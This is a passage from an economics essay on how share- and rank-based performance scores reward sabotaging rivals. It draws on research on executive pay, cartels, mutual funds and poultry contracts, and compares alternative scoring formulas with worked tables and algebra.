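If the score changes smoothly, the actor will also accept some loss of its own to make a rival lose. Switching from a ratio to a difference reduces how much a leader will lose to inflict a given loss on its rival and increases that amount for an actor that is behind, but can't bring it to zero. In Donelson's nuclear example, the difference made a ruinous war look like a success for the country that started behind.

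Under a ranking, harming a rival helps only if it lets the actor overtake that rival or avoid being overtaken. Most of the companies that Colucci describes use rankings. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans (2024) found in *Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures* that companies that pay their CEOs for performance relative to a comparison group tend to publish information that lowers the share prices of the companies in that group, sometimes naming them.

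An earlier draft, *Relative Performance Evaluation and Sabotage* (2021), used data on 488 companies from 2006 to 2016. On days when a company published earnings guidance, the peers whose share performance affected its CEO's pay performed 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points worse than the peers whose profits affected it. The effect was strongest for peers close to the company in the ranking, especially near the end of its financial year. The company's own shares also traded less on those days, which suggests it gave investors less useful information about itself.

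Companies chose their own pay plans and peers, so these results are weaker evidence than those from a randomised experiment. The peers' prices didn't recover afterwards, so the information was probably accurate, and investors may have benefited from it.

Companies can also hurt their peers by hiring away their staff. ECGI's *Costly Sabotage* describes research finding that companies poached more of a rival's skilled, long-serving employees immediately after adding it to their comparison group. The rivals didn't poach more in return, which they might have done if both companies had started to need the same skills.

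Relative pay also gives managers a reason not to help competitors. *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation* finds that companies with relative pay plans publish fewer forecasts that investors would find useful and redact more of their mandatory filings, probably because this information would help competitors make better investments.

Some boards seem to avoid relative pay because it can encourage executives to sabotage rivals. In *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* (2020), Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo found that members of cartels, which agree not to compete aggressively, were about 60% more likely than other companies to use relative pay, and often dropped it when the authorities broke up the cartel. The researchers argue that a cartel makes relative pay safer for shareholders by preventing its members from starting price wars. The data include only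 cartels that the authorities detected.

An employer can keep the comparison and reduce the reward for winning. In laboratory tournaments, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2011) found that a larger gap between the prizes led to more effort and more sabotage, so a smaller gap is likely to reduce both. Participants also sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage".

### Seven changes and two tests

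The table shows how share, difference and seven possible replacements respond to two events. The actor starts with 60 units and its rival with 40. In the first event, each side loses 10 units. In the second, the actor destroys 10 of the rival's units without losing any of its own. T₀ is the starting total, 100.

| Measure | Formula | Start | Each loses 10 | Only the rival loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
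| Share | A ÷ T | 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Difference | A − B | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Own amount | A | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Share of the original total | A ÷ T₀ | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Lead over an outside benchmark of 50 | A − 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Share, with a floor on own amount | A ÷ T, or 0 if A is below 55 | 60% | 0 | 66.7% |
| Share, with a floor on the total | A ÷ T, or 0 if T is below 85 | 60% | 0 | 66.7% |
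| Share plus a weight on the total | 100 × A ÷ T + 0.5 × T | 110 | 102.5 | 111.7 |
| Own amount times share | A × A ÷ T | 36 | 31.25 | 40 |

All seven replacements score the equal loss as a failure, but only three of them (own amount, share of the original total and the outside benchmark) give no reward for destroying the rival's units. These three don't penalise it either, so an actor with another reason to hurt its rival could do so without lowering its score.

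### Own amount and share of the original total

Judging people by their own amount exposes them to luck, because recessions and booms change a manager's results regardless of skill. That isn't always a reason to compare them with others instead. Holmström warns against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because executives need to consider those prices when deciding how much to invest.

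An absolute measure also offers little protection if the rules turn a higher share into a larger amount. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment does this, so even a miner who cares only about income can gain from destroying other miners' blocks.

Dividing the actor's own amount by the original total, T₀, gives a percentage that doesn't rise just because the market shrinks. As long as T₀ stays fixed, this measure ranks outcomes exactly as the actor's own amount does. But the baseline gets out of date. If the market doubles for reasons unrelated to the firms in it, a firm that started with 60% and kept the same share will score 120%.

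Updating the baseline brings the original problem back after a delay. Suppose each year's baseline is the previous year's total. The firm whose scare campaign left it with 50 of 80 total sales scores 50% in the first year, because the baseline is still 100. From the second year on, the baseline is 80 and the firm scores 62.5%. Compared with a steady 60%, it loses 10 points in the first year and gains 2.5 in every later year, so it makes up the loss by the end of the fifth year and is ahead after that. A manager who expects to leave after three years would therefore have no reason to start a scare campaign.

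American regulators set their target for bank capital in dollars, so it had no denominator that could change. But a fixed dollar target would become outdated if the banks kept growing.

### A benchmark the actor can't influence

An outside benchmark can remove some of the luck that affects everyone without rewarding sabotage. A farm could compare its harvest with the amount expected for that year's rainfall, which farmers can't change. Residual income applies the same idea to investment, because a manager can't improve the score by changing the company's cost of capital.

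The benchmark has to reflect the conditions the actor faces. *rTSR* (Ma, Shin and Wang, 2019) found that stock indices were considerably noisier benchmarks than groups of specific companies. A board that uses an index to discourage sabotage may therefore make the CEO's pay depend more on luck.

A company can also have some influence on an index. Colucci notes that seven technology companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500's value, so each of them is partly competing with itself when it tries to beat the index. Many boards that choose an index rank their company among its members, so overtaking a member still raises the company's rank. Overtaking one member moves a company up about 0.2 percentile points in a group of 500, compared with 5 in a group of 20, so the incentive is much weaker in a large group.

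Mutual funds show another possible drawback of outside benchmarks. *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2024) compares funds that judge their managers against other funds with funds that judge them only against a market index. In its model, a manager can copy an index, which cancels out much of the incentive to look for better investments. Copying the average of other managers is harder because nobody can see their private research.

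The funds that compared managers with peers beat the others by 0.78 percentage points a year before fees, when each fund's return was measured against the benchmark in its prospectus. The peer comparisons may not explain the whole gap, because funds chose their own pay schemes and those that used peer comparisons tended to have more demanding investors. A single fund can probably do little to lower other funds' returns, so peer comparisons are safer here than in an industry with three or four companies.

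### Floors

A floor on the actor's own amount limits how much it can sacrifice. With the floor of 55 in the table, the leader can give up only 5 of its 60 units, but it still gains by using those 5 to destroy as much of the rival as possible. Gray and Payne's recovery condition for nuclear war has the same weakness.

A floor on the total also gives the rival some protection, because it can make threats work again. If the laggard in the table can credibly threaten to respond to an attack by pushing the total below 85, the leader has to take the threat seriously, since both would then score zero. But an outside shock could also push the total below the floor. If a recession cut it to 80, all actors would score zero however well they had done, and their scores would give them no reason to improve until the total recovered.

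About a third of the companies Colucci describes use a weaker kind of floor, which limits a CEO's payout for relative performance if shareholders have lost money. WTW's *Trends in relative total shareholder return plan design* (2025) reports that these limits became more common between 2018 and 2025.

However, 95% of the companies with a limit set it at 100% of the target payout. Under the typical plan, payouts start at the 25th percentile of the comparison group, reach the target at the 50th and keep rising until the 80th. In a year when shareholders lose money, the CEO therefore gains nothing if the company rises from the 50th percentile to the 80th, but still gains if it rises from the 25th to the 50th. The limit is the same whether shareholders have lost 1% or 50%.

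A floor can protect the people being scored instead of protecting the total. American chicken companies often pay farmers according to how they perform relative to other farmers. Knoeber and Thurman (1995), in *Don't Count Your Chickens*, found that such contracts moved most of the risk, mainly price risk, from the farmers to the companies. But a farmer can still lose pay by ranking badly.

A new US rule would prevent poultry companies from cutting farmers' pay because of a poor ranking but still allow bonuses, according to Western Livestock Journal's *USDA delays poultry industry rule* (2026). Farmers would still gain from ranking higher but have less to lose from ranking lower. The Agricultural Marketing Service (2026), part of the US Department of Agriculture, has delayed the rule from July 2026 to the end of 2027 while it considers what to do with the rule.

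### A positive weight on the total

Adding a reward for the total can remove the incentive to destroy, but only if the weight on the total is large enough. In the table, the equal loss raises the leader's share by 2.5 points and reduces the total by 20 units, so the weight must exceed 0.125 points per unit for the loss to lower the leader's score. Destroying 10 of the rival's units, with no loss to the leader, raises the share by 6.7 points, so the weight must exceed 0.67. Destroying all 40 raises the share by 40 points, so the weight must exceed 1.

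A weight that is high enough today may be too low later. If the total fell from 100 to 50, each unit destroyed after that could add twice as many points to a share, and the weight needed to prevent complete destruction would double from 1 to 2.

If the measure is the difference A − B, adding *w* times the total gives (1 + *w*)A − (1 − *w*)B. When *w* is 1, B drops out and the score is twice the actor's own amount. If *w* is above 1, the actor's score also rises when its rival's amount does.

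*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) uses a similar weight to measure how far players' interests conflict. The measure is the smallest weight on the players' combined payoff that makes one of the best outcomes for the group an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (3 points each for two cooperators, or 5 and 0 if one defects), cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 plus 6 times the weight, and defecting scores 5 plus 5 times the weight, so the smallest sufficient weight is 2. If the weighted total is added to each player's lead instead of their points, cooperating scores 6 times the weight, defecting still scores 5 plus 5 times the weight, and the smallest sufficient weight rises to 5.

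The total here has to be the number of points the players earn. Their leads always add up to zero, so no amount of weight on that sum would change anyone's behaviour.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the economic theory of when to reward individuals and when to reward groups. Rewarding people for how they compare with one another is useful when the same luck affects everyone, while group rewards are better when people can help or sabotage one another. The main drawback of group rewards is free riding. If ten people share the total equally, someone who produces ten more units receives only one of them.

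It can also be hard to decide what belongs in the total. Buyers' benefits are harder to measure than profits, but a bonus that leaves them out can reward managers for harming customers. If the two managers in the 120 − Q market get a bonus based on the firms' combined profit, they will restrict output as a cartel would. Compared with the ordinary equilibrium, combined profit rises by 400 but buyers lose 1,400, so the total for firms and buyers falls by 1,000.

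### Own amount times share

Another option is to multiply a share by a power of the actor's own amount:

A^k × A/T

The number *k* sets how much own amount counts. If *k* is zero, the score is an ordinary share.

To find out which losses pay, let *s* be the actor's share, and suppose the actor loses a small fraction *x* of its own amount while its rivals lose a small fraction *y* of theirs. The first part of the score, A^k, falls by a fraction of about *kx*. The share changes by a fraction of about (1 − *s*)(*y* − *x*), since the total falls by *sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*. The score therefore rises when:

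(1 − *s*)*y* > (1 + *k* − *s*)*x*

The table shows results for an actor with a 60% share. The last column gives the break-even price, *s*/(1 + *k* − *s*).

| *k* | How many times the actor's percentage loss its rivals must lose | Own units it will give up per rival unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 26 | 0.06 |

If *k* is 1, the actor can lose 2% of its own amount and still raise its score only if the rivals lose more than 7% of theirs. But if the actor loses nothing (*x* is zero), any loss to the rivals (*y* above zero) raises its score, whatever the value of *k*.

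Even so, this score can greatly improve an optimiser's choices. In the Dinkelbach example, the firm scored on share chose the severe scare, which cut its sales from 60 to 20. Doing nothing becomes the best option when *k* is above about 0.26, and expanding becomes the best when *k* is above about 0.70. But if the firm could also halve its rivals' sales without any loss to itself, it would do that as well as expand.

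The drawbacks of this score depend on *k*. A higher value makes the actor less willing to sacrifice its own units, but also exposes it to more of the luck that a share would filter out. There is no obvious way to choose *k*, and the safest value depends on how much actors must give up to harm their rivals.

*An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* uses a similar score for agents that value both dominance and growth. Each agent's utility is its own power raised to an exponent between 2 and 3, divided by the sum of every agent's squared power. An exponent of 2 rewards only dominance, and the main version of the model uses 2.5.

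Suppose an agent has 60 units of power and its rival has 40. An attack raises the agent's immediate utility only if the rival's percentage loss is more than 1.8 times the agent's when the exponent is 2.5, or more than 2.6 times when it is 3. In units, each unit spent on the attack must destroy more than 1.21 or 1.75 of the rival's units, respectively. *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* assumes that power does more when used to harm than to help, and in a worked example each unit spent on harm destroys three. At that rate, even an agent with the strongest preference for growth gains immediately by attacking. It would hold back only because of expected later consequences, such as retaliation or the loss of a partner that could have helped it grow. The model is hypothetical, and the paper leaves testing it against real history to future work.
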